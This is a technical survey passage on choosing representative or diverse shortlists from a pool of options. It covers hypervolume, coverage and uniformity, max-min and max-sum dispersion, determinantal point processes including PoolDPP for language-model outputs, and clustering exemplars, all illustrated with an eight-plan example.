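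*The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020), a survey of the algorithms, gives the main theoretical reason for using hypervolume, which is strict monotonicity with respect to set dominance. If one list matches or beats every plan on another, and the reverse isn't true, the first list always has the larger hypervolume. According to the survey, only measures based on hypervolume have this property. Covering radius lacks it when the list may include dominated plans. In the example, replacing B with the inferior G in the list A, B and E leaves the radius at 3.16 but reduces the area from 62 to 58.

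*Lazy Greedy Hypervolume Subset Selection from Large Candidate Solution Sets* (2020) reports that finding the best list for two criteria takes time proportional to *nk* + *n* log *n*. With three or more criteria the problem is NP-hard, so people use greedy methods and genetic algorithms instead. Greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the best possible hypervolume because hypervolume is submodular, meaning that the uncovered part of a plan's rectangle can only shrink as the list grows. Lin's count of dominated plans has the same property and the same guarantee. In the example, greedy selection finds the best list by taking C, which covers 48 units, then E, which adds 12, and then B, which adds 5.

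The reference point can change which plans are selected. If it is at (1, 1), the lowest score on each criterion, the rectangles of A and F have no area, so neither plan can be selected. Lowering the reference point on both criteria favours the extreme plans.

| Reference point | Three plans that cover the most |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | B, C, E |
| (−5, −5) | a tie between A, B, E; A, C, E; and B, E, F |
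| (−10, −10) | A, C, F |

A lower reference point favors A and F because it counts many more people who care about only one criterion, which one of those plans serves best. For example, every plan has a speed above zero, so a person who asks for a speed of at least −5 has in effect no speed requirement.

*A Polynomial-Time Inner Approximation Algorithm for Multi-Objective and Parametric Optimization* (2025) uses the convention of placing the reference point one unit beyond the worst skyline score on each criterion. In the example, this puts the reference point at (0, 0), and the list B, C and E has the largest hypervolume. But if the scores are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one unit is as long as the whole scale, and the same convention puts the reference point at −8 on each criterion in the old units. Four lists then tie for the largest hypervolume, and B, C and E is not among them.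 Anyone who reports a hypervolume should therefore also report the reference point and the scale.

### Three tests of a representation

*Measuring the quality of discrete representations of efficient sets* (Sayın, 2000) proposes three attributes a decision-maker can use to judge whether a summary of the skyline is satisfactory.

- Coverage asks how far any skyline plan is from its nearest listed plan, which is the covering radius again.
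- Uniformity asks how far apart the two closest listed plans are. A high value means that no place goes to a near-duplicate.
- Cardinality is the number of plans on the list.

These three goals conflict. Showing more plans improves coverage but crowds the list, and even at a fixed length, the plans that give the best coverage can differ from those that give the best uniformity. When the list in the example has room for two plans, B and E give the best coverage, with a radius of 4.12. A and F give the best uniformity, at 12.73 points apart, but leave the middle of the skyline unrepresented.

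The three tests are still in use. *On the quality of discrete representations in multiple objective programming* (2010) sorted the existing measures under the same three headings, with uniformity renamed spacing. Weuste and Stiglmayr (2026), in *Representing the Non-dominated Set of Multi-objective Optimization Problems with Polyhedral Ordering Cones*, treat choosing a summary as itself an optimization problem with three goals. They also describe a method by Humbert-Ropers and colleagues that fixes the length of the list, finds the lists with the best coverage and breaks ties by spacing. In the example, this method breaks the three-way tie at 3.16 by choosing A, C and F, whose closest members are 5.39 apart.

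The table compares five shortlists on these measures. The last column assumes linear utilities with weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a person who sees the shortlist only once.

| Shortlist | Covering radius (lower is better) | Uniformity (higher is better) | Area covered, out of 68 | Maximum regret ratio | People whose favourite is omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, E | 3.16 | 4.12 | 62 | 10% | 32% |
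| A, C, E | 3.16 | 5.00 | 62 | 10% | 55% |
| A, C, F | 3.16 | 5.39 | 54 | 6.3% | 48% |
| B, C, E | 4.12 | 1.41 | 65 | 10% | 45% |
| A, B, F | 4.47 | 4.12 | 51 | 7.6% | 25% |

The list of A, B and F leaves out the favourite plan of the fewest people, but it has the worst radius and the smallest area. Radius and area depend on where plans lie, whereas the number of people who prefer a plan also depends on how sharply the skyline bends there. B and C are close together, so they are nearly interchangeable under a distance measure, but B is the favourite of 30% of people and C of 7%, because B sits at a sharp bend next to A.

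*Representative Skylines using Threshold-based Preference Distributions* makes a related criticism, describing most definitions of a representative skyline as intuitive attempts to spread *k* points out, and aims for a more principled objective. *Solution Subset Selection for Final Decision Making in Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (2020) tries to provide one by assuming that each plan in the set is equally likely to be the person's favourite and choosing the list with the smallest expected loss. The assumption is doubtful because it gives D the same chance as B in the example, although no weighted sum ranks D first. It also gives a region of the skyline more influence when a generator produces more plans there.

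### Units and decoys

Nanongkai and colleagues, who favour regret-minimizing sets, object to both representative skylines. By their definitions, Lin's rule is scale invariant but not stable, and the reverse is true of Tao's.

Lin's rule is the one a car dealer could manipulate by adding inferior cars. In the eight-plan example, adding one decoy plan that scores 5 for savings and 6.5 for speed is enough. Only D dominates the decoy, so the best list now has to include D, along with E and either B or C. A planner that generates many slightly worse variants of one design has the same effect without anyone cheating.

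Tao's rule is unaffected by dominated plans, but its results depend on units. If savings are scored out of 100 and speed still out of 10, A becomes (100, 1) and savings make up nearly all of every distance. The best lists are then B, D and F or B, E and F. Neither was among the three lists that tied before, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

The usual solution is to divide each criterion by its range before measuring distance. Tao and colleagues assume scores scaled to run from 0 to 1, and *A Polynomial-Time Inner Approximation Algorithm* includes the division in its definition of coverage error. That definition takes the range from the skyline alone, so a dominated plan with a terrible score cannot widen it. However, a plan that is slightly better than all others on one criterion and terrible on another is on the skyline, so it can still widen the range. Dividing by the range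 also assumes that the full range of savings matters as much as the full range of speed, which a person choosing between plans that all cost about the same would reject.

Ignoring dominated plans makes Tao's rule only partly stable, because deleting a skyline plan such as D can still change the result. Without D, the list A, B and F, which omits the fewest favourites, would also have a radius of 3.16 and would join the tie. A defender of the rule can answer that D deserves this influence because some people have minimum requirements that only D meets, but if there are no such people, D is junk.

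Weuste and Stiglmayr raise another problem with distance, which arises once the person has stated part of her preference. Suppose she says that savings matter at least as much as speed. Software can apply this preference by replacing each plan's speed score with the sum of its speed and savings scores, then computing an ordinary skyline, which here contains only A and B. But the replacement also changes the distances between plans, so the best summary of the transformed plans may not be the best summary of the originals. Weuste and Stiglmayr define a distance that matches the stated preference, under which A and B are 2.35 apart instead of 4.12.

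Hypervolume avoids both original objections. A dominated plan's rectangle lies inside another's, so it adds no area. Multiplying a criterion by a constant multiplies every area by the same constant, so the best list stays the same, provided the reference point is rescaled too. Only the choice of reference point remains arbitrary.

### Comparing the measures on real fronts

Boehmer and Wittmann compared uniformity and coverage with a new measure, *directed coverage*. They had noticed that ordinary coverage is the same whichever of two plans stands for the other. Suppose one plan scores 1 and 0 and another scores 0 and a tiny amount. Showing either leaves the other equally far away, though the first plan is much better on one criterion and almost as good on the other. Directed coverage adds up only the points by which the omitted plan beats the listed one. In the eight-plan example, showing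 only B and E gives a directed coverage of 1, so nobody whose weights add up to 1 loses more than a point.

Boehmer and Wittmann also tested the measures against formal requirements. Under uniformity and ordinary coverage, improving a listed plan can get it removed. The improvement may bring it closer to its neighbours, making it a near-duplicate under uniformity and easier for another plan to represent under ordinary coverage. Directed coverage never removes a plan for improving. However, only ordinary coverage, of the three, always lists an outlier, meaning a plan farther from every other plan than any two of the others are from each other. Someone who fears losing the pool's one unconventional plan therefore has a reason to prefer ordinary coverage.

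The experiments compared the best lists under each measure on 19 fronts, each with two or three criteria and at most 200 plans. Six of the fronts come from simulated agents that perform a simple task and are scored on two criteria. The table shows the average results on these six fronts for lists containing 5% of the plans. Each figure is a percentage of the best value among the three lists.

| List optimized for | Covering radius (lower is better) | Directed coverage (lower is better) | Hypervolume (higher is better) |
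|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | 123% | 188% | 94.8% |
| Coverage | 100% | 170% | 98.3% |
| Directed coverage | 280% | 100% | 100% |

The three lists are within about 5% of one another in hypervolume, but the list optimized for directed coverage leaves some plan almost three times as far from its nearest representative as necessary. That ratio rises to nearly five when the lists contain 25% of the plans. A team that reported only hypervolume might therefore miss how much the choice of rule matters. Boehmer and Wittmann didn't ask people to choose from the lists, so their results don't show which rule omits people's favourite plans least often.

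The skyline grows quickly with the number of criteria, which makes it harder to summarize. Tao and colleagues found 30,663 skyline points among a million points with four conflicting criteria. Ten plans can trace a curve, but they show little of a skyline that large.

*Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) argues that identifying a few relevant plans is generally better than showing the whole trade-off. It discusses *knees*, which are plans where a small gain on any criterion requires a large loss on another. E is the clearest knee in the example. Moving from E to F gains 1 point of speed but loses 3 of savings, and moving from E to D gains 1 point of savings but loses 2 of speed.

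*Do We Really Need to Approach the Entire Pareto Front* (2026) considers searches with many criteria and a tight limit on how many plans the program can evaluate. The program often cannot find a good approximation of the front in these searches, so the decision-maker may do better with one balanced plan close to the front than with a well-spread set far from it. The paper restricts this advice to such cases. It grants that a well-represented front gives the fullest view of the trade-offs, and that exploring it helps people understand the problem and refine their preferences.

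When a good pool already exists, the limit is the reader's time, and the argument for showing a single plan is much weaker. In the example, B and C tie at equal weights, so either is a natural balanced choice. Showing only C would omit the favourite of 93% of people. Showing only B would omit the favourite of 70% and halve the utility of someone who cares only about speed.

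## Choosing options that differ from one another

The earlier rules all use recorded scores. For essays, search results or pieces of code, a program often has no scores and can only estimate how similar any two options are. That estimate is enough to apply the third position, that the plans on a shortlist should differ from one another as much as possible.

Supporters of this approach argue that near-copies waste the reader's attention. Borodin, Jain and colleagues (2012), in *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Dynamic Updates*, note that people who search databases lose interest as the number of results grows, so each place on the list is valuable. Gollapudi and Sharma (2009), in *An Axiomatic Approach for Result Diversification*, searched a commercial product site for "cd player" and found that Sony made seven of the top ten results. Their diversified list had four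 Sony players and raised the number of brands from four to seven.

Similarly, according to *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), regenerating a language model's response ten times gives ten different texts that often express the same idea, because the model generates each one independently.

Showing different options also helps when a program doesn't know what the person wants. Gollapudi and Sharma give the example of the search query "eclipse", which could refer to an event in the sky or a piece of software. If a search engine fills the page with results for the more likely meaning, people who meant the other one find nothing they can use. Varying the options helps if similar options suit the same people, so that someone who dislikes plan B would probably dislike C too but might like F.

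### Two measures of dispersion

*Dispersion* measures how far apart the plans in a shortlist are. Researchers first studied it in location theory, to place facilities such as the branches of a franchise so that they don't compete with one another. Two versions are common:

- *Max-min dispersion* is another name for Sayın's uniformity, the distance between the two closest plans on the list.
- *Max-sum dispersion* is the total of the distances between all pairs of plans on the list.

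On the skyline of the eight-plan example, the list of three with the highest max-min dispersion is A, C and F, whose closest members, A and C, are 5.39 apart. The max-sum rule picks A, B and F, whose distances total 26.29, compared with 26.18 for A, C and F. B is only 4.12 from A, but it is farther from F than C is, and in the sum this more than makes up for being closer to A.

Under the max-sum rule, once A and F are on the list, the choice of third plan hardly changes the total. A and F are 12.73 apart, so the distances from any other plan to A and to F add up to at least 12.73, and the total for the three plans is at least 25.46. The best third plan gives a total only 3% above this minimum.

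With more places, the max-sum rule can even choose duplicates. Suppose six plans lie along a line at positions 0, 0, 4, 6, 10 and 10, and the list has four places. Max-sum would show both copies at each end, for a total distance of 40. Max-min would show the plans at 0, 4, 6 and 10, for a total of only 32. *DisC Diversity* (2012) found the same pattern in a plot of clustered points, where max-sum concentrated on the outskirts and max-min covered the data better.

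### The farthest-first algorithm

The greedy algorithm used in the previous section to keep the covering radius small also works for max-min dispersion. The algorithm, called *farthest-first*, starts with any plan, then repeatedly adds the plan that is farthest from its nearest plan already on the list. The next section covers its use for the clustering problem called *k-center*.

Starting from A, farthest-first adds F, which is 12.73 away. For the third place, it compares each remaining plan's distance to the nearer of A and F. These distances are 4.12 for B, 5.39 for C, 5 for D and 3.16 for E, so it adds C, which gives the best possible list of three. For the fourth place, D and E tie at 3.16, and either choice gives a list whose closest members are 3.16 apart. The best possible list of four is A, B, D and F, whose closest members are 4.12 apart.

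The algorithm always achieves at least half of the best possible dispersion, provided that distances satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The proof is short:

1. Let the best list of *k* plans have a smallest distance of *L*. Draw a circle of radius *L*/2 around each of its plans, and count a plan as inside only if it is strictly closer to the centre than *L*/2.
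2. No plan lies inside two circles, because their centres would then be less than *L* apart.
3. While farthest-first has chosen fewer than *k* plans, at least one circle contains none of them. The plan at the centre of that circle is at least *L*/2 from everything chosen so far.
4. Farthest-first adds a plan at least as far away as that one. Every plan it adds is therefore at least *L*/2 from all earlier ones.

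No fast method can guarantee more than half of the best value unless P = NP. Suppose the distance between two people is 2 if they know each other and 1 if they don't. The smallest distance in a list of *k* people is then 2 only if they all know one another. A method that always achieved more than half of the best value would have to find such a list whenever one existed, which is an NP-hard problem. Ravi, Rosenkrantz and Tayi (1994) proved in *Heuristic and Special Case Algorithms for Dispersion Problems* that without the triangle inequality, no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value. *Comments on the Paper*, a later note on their work, credits them with both the guarantee of one half and the proof that it cannot be improved.

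The condition on distances can fail when the options are texts. Software usually compares texts by their *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns so that similar texts get nearby lists. A common distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which breaks the triangle inequality. For embeddings at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distances from the first to the second and from the second to the third add up to 0.59, but the distance from the first to the third is 1. Farthest-first still picks the same texts as it would with the straight-line distance between embeddings scaled to length 1, but its guarantee falls from a half to a quarter when measured by the cosine distance.

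### Guarantees for max-sum, and adding quality

Max-sum dispersion is also NP-hard. According to Borodin and colleagues, the guarantee for a greedy algorithm that adds one plan at a time improved from a quarter of the best total to a half. *Improved Approximation Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Search-Diversification Problems* (2022) reports that, for distances in general, beating one half requires a running time that grows faster than any fixed power of the pool's size if a standard conjecture about finding hidden groups in random networks is true.

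Better approximations are possible for distances of *negative type*, a class that includes ordinary straight-line distance. For these, *Max-sum diversity via convex programming* (Cevallos, Eisenbrand and Zenklusen, 2015) gives an algorithm that comes as close to the best total as the user likes, although its running time rises as the permitted gap shrinks.

Neither kind of dispersion considers whether the options are any good, so most practical versions add a quality term. Gollapudi and Sharma's max-sum objective is

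(*k* − 1) × (sum of the plans' qualities) + 2λ × (sum of the distances between pairs)

where λ sets how much difference counts against quality. The factor *k* − 1 balances the two parts, because there are more pairs than plans. They showed that this is ordinary max-sum dispersion with a new distance, which is the two plans' qualities plus 2λ times the old distance. Each quality then appears in *k* − 1 pairs, and the guarantee of one half carries over. Borodin and colleagues extended the guarantee to any submodular measure of quality that never falls when an item is added, such as one in which a second article on the same subject adds less than the first.

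In the eight-plan example, suppose a plan's quality is its weighted sum, with weights of 0.6 on savings and 0.4 on speed. With λ at 0, the best list is B, C and G, the same as in plain ranking. It is A, B and C at 0.1, A, B and E at 0.2, and A, B and F at 0.5. The method doesn't determine which λ is right, and computing quality again requires weights that the person may not know.

Gollapudi and Sharma make a similar argument for a max-min objective, which adds the lowest quality on the list to λ times the smallest distance between plans. They replace the distance with the average of the two plans' qualities plus λ times the old distance, and claim that the two problems are equivalent, which isn't true in general. For example, if two plans have qualities of 0 and 10 and are 1 apart, and λ is 1, their objective is 1 but the new distance is 6. Farthest-first therefore has its guarantee for the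 new distance, not for their original objective.

### Eight requirements that no rule can meet together

Gollapudi and Sharma proposed eight axioms that any diversification rule should satisfy and proved that no rule satisfies all of them. The table also shows how three objectives fare against these axioms. The objective in the last column scores each item by its relevance plus λ times its average distance from everything else in the pool, then picks the *k* items with the highest scores.

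| Axiom | What it requires | Max-sum | Max-min | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance | Multiplying all relevances and distances by one positive number leaves the list unchanged | yes | yes | yes |
| Consistency | The list stays the same if its items become more relevant and farther apart while the others become less relevant and closer | yes | no | no |
| Richness | Any set of items can be the best list, given suitable relevances and distances | yes | yes | yes |
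| Stability | The best list of *k* + 1 items contains the best list of *k* | no | no | yes |
| Independence of irrelevant attributes | A list's value does not depend on the relevance of unlisted items or on the distances between them | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity | Adding an item never lowers a list's value | yes | yes | yes |
| Strength of relevance | The rule does not ignore relevance | yes | yes | yes |
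| Strength of similarity | The rule does not ignore similarity | yes | yes | yes |

Stability is the axiom whose violation a reader would notice. In the eight-plan example, the best max-min list of three is A, C and F, and the best list of four is A, B, D and F. A person who liked C and asked for one more option would find that C had disappeared. Farthest-first avoids this because it builds each longer list by adding to the shorter one. The drawback is the gap between 3.16 and 4.12 found earlier.

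Gollapudi and Sharma tested the three objectives on the titles of Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the meanings of ambiguous words such as "jaguar". For each of 1,000 titles, they used a program to choose ten of the top 30 results from a commercial search engine. In about 75% of cases, the chosen ten covered more of the listed meanings than the engine's own top ten, usually with little loss of relevance. Max-min covered meanings best overall, and max-sum gave the least relevant lists. Scoring lists by how many meanings they cover favours diversification by design, and the study did not test whether users found the page they wanted.

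### Determinantal point processes

While dispersion compares plans in pairs, a *determinantal point process* (DPP) assigns a probability to each possible set of plans, with high probabilities for sets of good, dissimilar plans. Physicists introduced DPPs in the 1970s to describe fermions (particles such as electrons), no two of which can occupy the same state.

A DPP starts from a table, or matrix, with one row and one column for each plan in the set. The entry for plans *i* and *j* is

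√(quality of *i*) × (similarity of *i* and *j*) × √(quality of *j*)

where the similarity of a plan to itself is 1. The probability of the set is proportional to the *determinant* of this matrix, a single number computed from all its entries. For two plans, it works out as

(quality of *i*) × (quality of *j*) × (1 − similarity²)

Two plans of quality 1 therefore have a determinant of 0.19 if their similarity is 0.9, and 0.99 if it is 0.1. For a set of any size, the determinant is the product of the plans' qualities multiplied by a factor that depends only on their similarities. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) explains that raising a plan's quality makes every set containing it more probable, and raising the similarity of two plans makes every set containing both less probable.

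The determinant can also be understood geometrically. If each plan is an arrow whose direction represents its content and whose length is the square root of its quality, the determinant is the square of the volume of the slanted box that the arrows span. Two arrows in nearly the same direction make the box thin, and two identical arrows make its volume zero.

This makes a DPP stricter than a rule based on pairs. Three arrows in a plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, are well separated in pairs, but the middle one is the sum of the other two, so the box is flat and the set has probability zero. A DPP can therefore exclude a compromise that combines features of two listed plans, even if many people would like it best. A DPP built on *d* numbers per plan can also never return more than *d* plans. With the arrows drawn from savings and speed alone, every list of three from the eight plans has probability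 zero. Embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which leaves room for a list of ten.

### Drawing a set and finding the likeliest one

An ordinary DPP can return a set of any size, while a *k-DPP* returns only sets of exactly *k* plans. Suppose a pool has two near-copies with a similarity of 0.9 and a third plan with a similarity of 0.1 to each, all of quality 1. A 2-DPP returns the two copies together about 9% of the time and each of the mixed pairs about 46% of the time. If both copies have a quality of 10, it returns them together about 49% of the time. The ratios between qualities therefore matter as much as λ did, although multiplying every quality by the same number does not change the probabilities.

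To draw a set, the standard sampler first picks *k* directions at random from those along which the pool varies, with a higher chance for directions with more variation. It then picks plans one at a time. A plan's chance of being picked depends on how much of its arrow lies within the space these directions span. After each pick, the sampler removes the part of that space that the chosen plan occupies, so similar plans are unlikely to be picked later.

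A user who wants the same list each time can choose the most probable set instead. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, so programs use a greedy algorithm, which at each step adds the plan whose arrow extends farthest outside the space spanned by the arrows of the plans already chosen. The resulting determinant is at least the largest possible determinant divided by (*k*!)², where *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. The divisor is 36 for three plans but about 13 trillion for ten, where the bound is too weak to show that the greedy algorithm works well and the evidence has to come from experiments.

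YouTube used DPPs at scale to re-rank its recommendations. Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) described the system in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes* and reported substantial short- and long-term increases in user engagement. Higher engagement means that people watched more, but it is weak evidence of whether the list included the video they would have liked best. Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025), in *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, studied DPPs for the French service pass Culture, which aims to broaden its users' cultural habits.

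### PoolDPP

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* applies the idea to generated text. Its method, *PoolDPP*, chooses a small set of texts from everything a language model could write. A DPP over all possible texts is impossible to compute, so PoolDPP works with a sample:

1. The language model writes a pool of *N* texts.
2. A second model turns each text into an embedding, scaled to length 1 so that only its direction matters.
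3. Each text gets a quality score, which is the probability the language model gives to the whole text, raised to the power 1/*T*. A low *T* favours the likeliest texts, and a high *T* makes all the qualities nearly equal, so that difference dominates.
4. The program either draws a set from the *k*-DPP on the pool or builds a likely set with the greedy algorithm.

A text that the model writes often is more likely to be in the pool, so drawing a set at random requires a correction. PoolDPP divides each text's quality by the probability that the model writes it, so that the pool represents the intended qualities on average. Duplicates in the pool are harmless because a set with two copies of a text has a determinant of zero and is never drawn. The greedy version needs no correction because it compares the texts directly.

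An error bound covers the drawing version. It limits the gap between the sets that PoolDPP returns and those that an ideal DPP over all possible texts would return. The gap, measured by the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical, is at most

*K*²ρ ÷ (*N* − *K* + 1)

where *K* is the number of texts returned and ρ is 1 or more and grows with the mismatch between the texts the model tends to write and those the ideal DPP would select. For a large pool, doubling its size roughly halves the bound.

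The pool size this requires depends heavily on the task and on *T*. At *T* = 1, a sharper version of the bound reaches 0.1 with 43 texts for a task on ambiguous database queries, 149 for continuing web text and 3,492 for school mathematics. Raising *T* to 1.05 on the mathematics task raises that to about 941,000. The main experiment used pools of 100. These figures are optimistic because they come from small models of each task, built from the texts in the pools. For web text, those texts held a median of 0.03% of the language model's total probability. The bound does not cover the greedy version.

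The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model, on three tasks. The table gives each method's results at its best setting. The next two sections cover clustering and *MMR*, a search method that weighs relevance against novelty.

| Method | Web text: quality | Web text: diversity | Database queries: readings found | Database queries: correct queries | Mathematics: lists with a right solution | Mathematics: right solutions on the list |
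|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | −39.4 | −8.45 | 23.3% | 39.4% | 92.5% | 68.2% |
| Clustering (K-means) | −40.3 | −4.70 | 24.0% | 36.4% | 90.5% | 56.0% |
| MMR | −37.7 | −3.75 | 24.6% | 33.1% | 91.2% | 50.6% |
| PoolDPP, drawing | −37.7 | −5.71 | 24.4% | 37.5% | 91.5% | 56.5% |
| PoolDPP, greedy | −40.0 | −2.36 | 25.1% | 32.2% | 91.5% | 50.2% |

#### Open-ended text

For web text, each method returned ten continuations for each of 50 passages. Quality is the average log probability that the language model gives a text, and diversity is the log determinant of the similarity matrix. Higher is better for both. The greedy version's lists were by far the most diverse, and their quality was about the same as with repeated sampling. One passage was about a dispute between the Rolling Stones and their former manager. Repeated sampling kept producing continuations about the dispute,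 while PoolDPP also produced some about concert venues, a particular album and the band's early career.

The greedy version directly maximizes the number used to score diversity, which partly explains its lead on that number. The methods ranked similarly under a different embedding model and under simple counts of repeated words, and no competing setting beat any greedy setting on both quality and diversity. The drawing version did worse than clustering at middling levels of diversity. The experiment compared texts with other texts and did not have people choose from the lists.

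#### Ambiguous database queries

The second task comes closer to measuring whether a method leaves out the option a user would prefer. In the Ambrosia dataset, each of 100 questions has two or three valid readings, and human annotators wrote a database query for each reading. Each method returned three queries, and a reading counted as found if running one of them gave exactly the same result as the annotators' query for that reading. For example, "Which terminals are in airports?" could mean terminals that are in every airport or in any airport. Repeated sampling returned three versions of the first reading, while PoolDPP returned both readings.

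The greedy version found 25.1% of the readings, compared with 23.3% for repeated sampling. Its lead over clustering was too small to rule out chance across questions. It also gave fewer correct queries, though with a lower *T* it kept correct queries at 39.2% and found 23.8% of the readings.

Even the best pools of 200 queries contained only 42% of the valid readings on average, so no selection rule could have found the rest. Every method in the comparison found only about half of the readings that the pools did contain. If the person is equally likely to have meant any valid reading, a list of three leaves out the one she meant about half the time when the pool contains it.

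#### Right and wrong reasoning

The third task used 50 word problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, with ten solutions per list. Choosing solutions that differed from one another didn't help. Repeated sampling produced a right solution in 92.5% of lists, and neither version of PoolDPP did better at any tested setting. The greedy version kept a right solution in 91.5% of lists, but 98.7% of the pools contained one, so selection discarded every right solution in about 7% of the pools that had any.

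Part of the reason is that the embeddings responded to the wrong features. The paper tested this by editing each solution in two ways. One edit changed the final answer or an arithmetic step, and the other changed only the wording, such as replacing "So" with "Therefore". A useful embedding would move farther for the mathematical edit. The paper reports how often this happened when comparing edits drawn from different solutions, where 50% would mean that the embedding cannot tell the two kinds apart.

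| Embedding model | Changed answer moved it more | Changed arithmetic step moved it more |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.2% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, told to attend to the mathematics | 15.1% | 84.2% |

Without a written instruction, rewording a solution nearly always changed its embedding more than making its answer wrong did. A list that looks diverse by such embeddings may therefore contain the same argument phrased ten ways. The instruction raised the number of distinct answers on the greedy version's lists from 1.75 to 1.94, but it did not raise the share of lists with a right solution. Adding each solution's final answer directly to its embedding raised that share to 97.5%. This shows that the selection method works when the distance reflects the differences that matter, but here that required knowing in advance to compare final answers.

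Choosing solutions that differ from one another helped more on harder problems. On 100 problems from MATH-500, the greedy version with the instructed embedding raised the share of lists containing a correct solution from 73.5% to 77.7%, and almost all of the gain came from the three hardest of the five levels. Clustering reached 76.3%, too close to the greedy version's result for the test to distinguish the two methods.

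### When the most distinctive plan is a bad one

A rule that rewards only difference can choose bad plans. Suppose the example had a ninth plan that scored 0 for both savings and speed. It would be about 10 away from both A and F, so max-min and max-sum would both choose it along with A and F.

Deleting dominated plans removes this one but leaves others that are almost as bad. A plan with 0 for savings and 10.1 for speed is on the skyline because no other plan is as fast. If it is added to the pool, max-min picks A, D and the new plan, and max-sum picks A, B and the new plan. F drops out of both lists, although it is better than the new plan for anyone whose weight on savings is above about 0.09.

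An obvious defence is to set a minimum quality and look for difference only among the plans that meet it. *Obtaining Approximately Optimal and Diverse Solutions via Dispersion* (2022) does this for optimization problems with too many solutions to list. At each step, a program searches for a solution that is good enough and as far as possible from those already chosen, so farthest-first works without a full list of candidates. In the eight-plan example, if the minimum is 80% of the best weighted sum, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, then A, B, C, E and G qualify, and max-min picks A, C and E. A strict minimum protects the reader from bad plans, but it also brings back the omissions that choosing for difference was supposed to prevent. Here, F fails to qualify under these weights, so a person who cares only about speed loses it before the search for difference begins.

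Max-sum's tendency to pick extreme options can also be an advantage, because a person with a linear utility always has a favourite on the outer edge of the pool. Under the evenly spread weights used earlier, the max-sum list of three omits the favourites of 25% of people, compared with 48% for the max-min list. With four places, max-sum picks A, B, E and F and omits the favourites of only 7%. Max-min picks A, B, D and F and still omits the favourites of 25%, because no weighted sum ranks D first. These figures come from one small pool with two criteria, and max-sum would do worse if many people had minimum requirements on both criteria, like the person who needs D.

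Generated text has no skyline to remove the worst options, so the method relies on the quality term to keep them out. PoolDPP uses the language model's own probability as its quality term, which helps to screen out off-topic texts but is less effective against mistakes. On the GSM8K problems, making all qualities nearly equal cut the share of right solutions on the list from 68% to 50%, while choosing the ten solutions most similar to the rest of the pool raised it to 77%. Right solutions to an easy problem tend to resemble one another, so an unusual solution is more likely to be wrong. A reader who can recognise the right solution needs only one of the ten to be right, but for a reader who can't, a more diverse list contains more wrong solutions that she might believe.

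## Choosing one option from each cluster

Choosing for difference fills a list with the extremes of a pool, which are often its least typical plans. Supporters of the fourth position want the list to show what the pool mostly contains. They observe that large pools are repetitive. Two hundred holiday plans might consist of beach weeks, city breaks and walking tours, with dozens of small variations on each. *Clustering* sorts plans into such groups by similarity, and an *exemplar* is the plan that represents its group on the shortlist. With one exemplar per group, a person can learn from a few plans which kinds exist. If the walking tour appeals to her, she can open its group and compare the variations, and she can skip the other groups with a fair idea of what they contain.

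This argument needs only a measure of similarity, not weights or recorded scores. It can fail if the groups are based on differences the person doesn't care about, or if the exemplar is a poor member of a good group. The eight-plan example shows how easy it is to choose a poor exemplar.

### Exemplars and averages

Three clustering methods are common:

- *k-center* chooses the *k* plans with the smallest covering radius, so that no plan in the pool is far from its exemplar. Tao and colleagues applied the same rule to the skyline alone.
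- *k-medoids* chooses the *k* plans with the smallest total distance, counting each plan's distance to its nearest exemplar. Each exemplar is the *medoid* of its group, the member with the smallest total distance to the others.
- *k-means* chooses *k* centres that make the total of the squared distances as small as possible. Each centre is the average of its group and need not be a real plan.

With three places to fill, k-means puts A in one group, B, C and G in a second, and D, E, F and H in a third. The average of the second group scores 8.33 for savings and 5.33 for speed, and the average of the third scores 3.25 and 8.5. No plan in the pool has those scores. The problem is worse for texts or itineraries, since the average of a train journey and a flight is not a journey. A program that uses k-means therefore has to replace each average with a real plan, often the nearest one. Here the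 nearest plans are G for the second group and H for the third.

k-medoids finds the same groups and also picks A, G and H, with a total distance of 8.48. G and H are both dominated. A person who cares only about speed gets 8 from H when she could have had 10 from F, so the maximum regret ratio is 20%. If weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the list omits the favourite of 80% of people.

This happens because skyline plans lie along the outer edge of the pool, while a medoid lies in the middle of its group and so tends to fall behind that edge. G is 1 point from both B and C, while B and C are 1.41 points apart, so G best represents the three even though it is the worst choice among them.

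k-center has the same weakness. The smallest covering radius for the whole pool is 2.83, and three lists achieve it: A and H with any one of B, C or G. All of them contain H, because H is the only plan within 2.83 of D, E and F alike.

Deleting the dominated plans before clustering solves the problem in this example. k-medoids then chooses A, E and either B or C. Another solution is to keep the groups but pick each exemplar differently. If the program takes the member of each group with the highest sum of savings and speed, it again chooses A, E and either B or C, which tie.

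| Method | Shortlist | Total distance | Covering radius | Maximum regret ratio | People whose favourite is omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-medoids, all eight plans | A, G, H | 8.48 | 2.83 | 20% | 80% |
| k-center, all eight plans | A, B, H | 8.89 | 2.83 | 20% | 50% |
| k-center, all eight plans | A, C, H | 8.89 | 2.83 | 20% | 73% |
| Farthest-first from A | A, C, F | 11.57 | 3.16 | 6.3% | 48% |
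| k-medoids, skyline only | A, B, E | 9.23 | 3.16 | 10% | 32% |
| k-medoids, skyline only | A, C, E | 9.23 | 3.16 | 10% | 55% |

The table measures distance over all eight plans. The lists that best represent the pool by this measure are among the worst for the people choosing from them.

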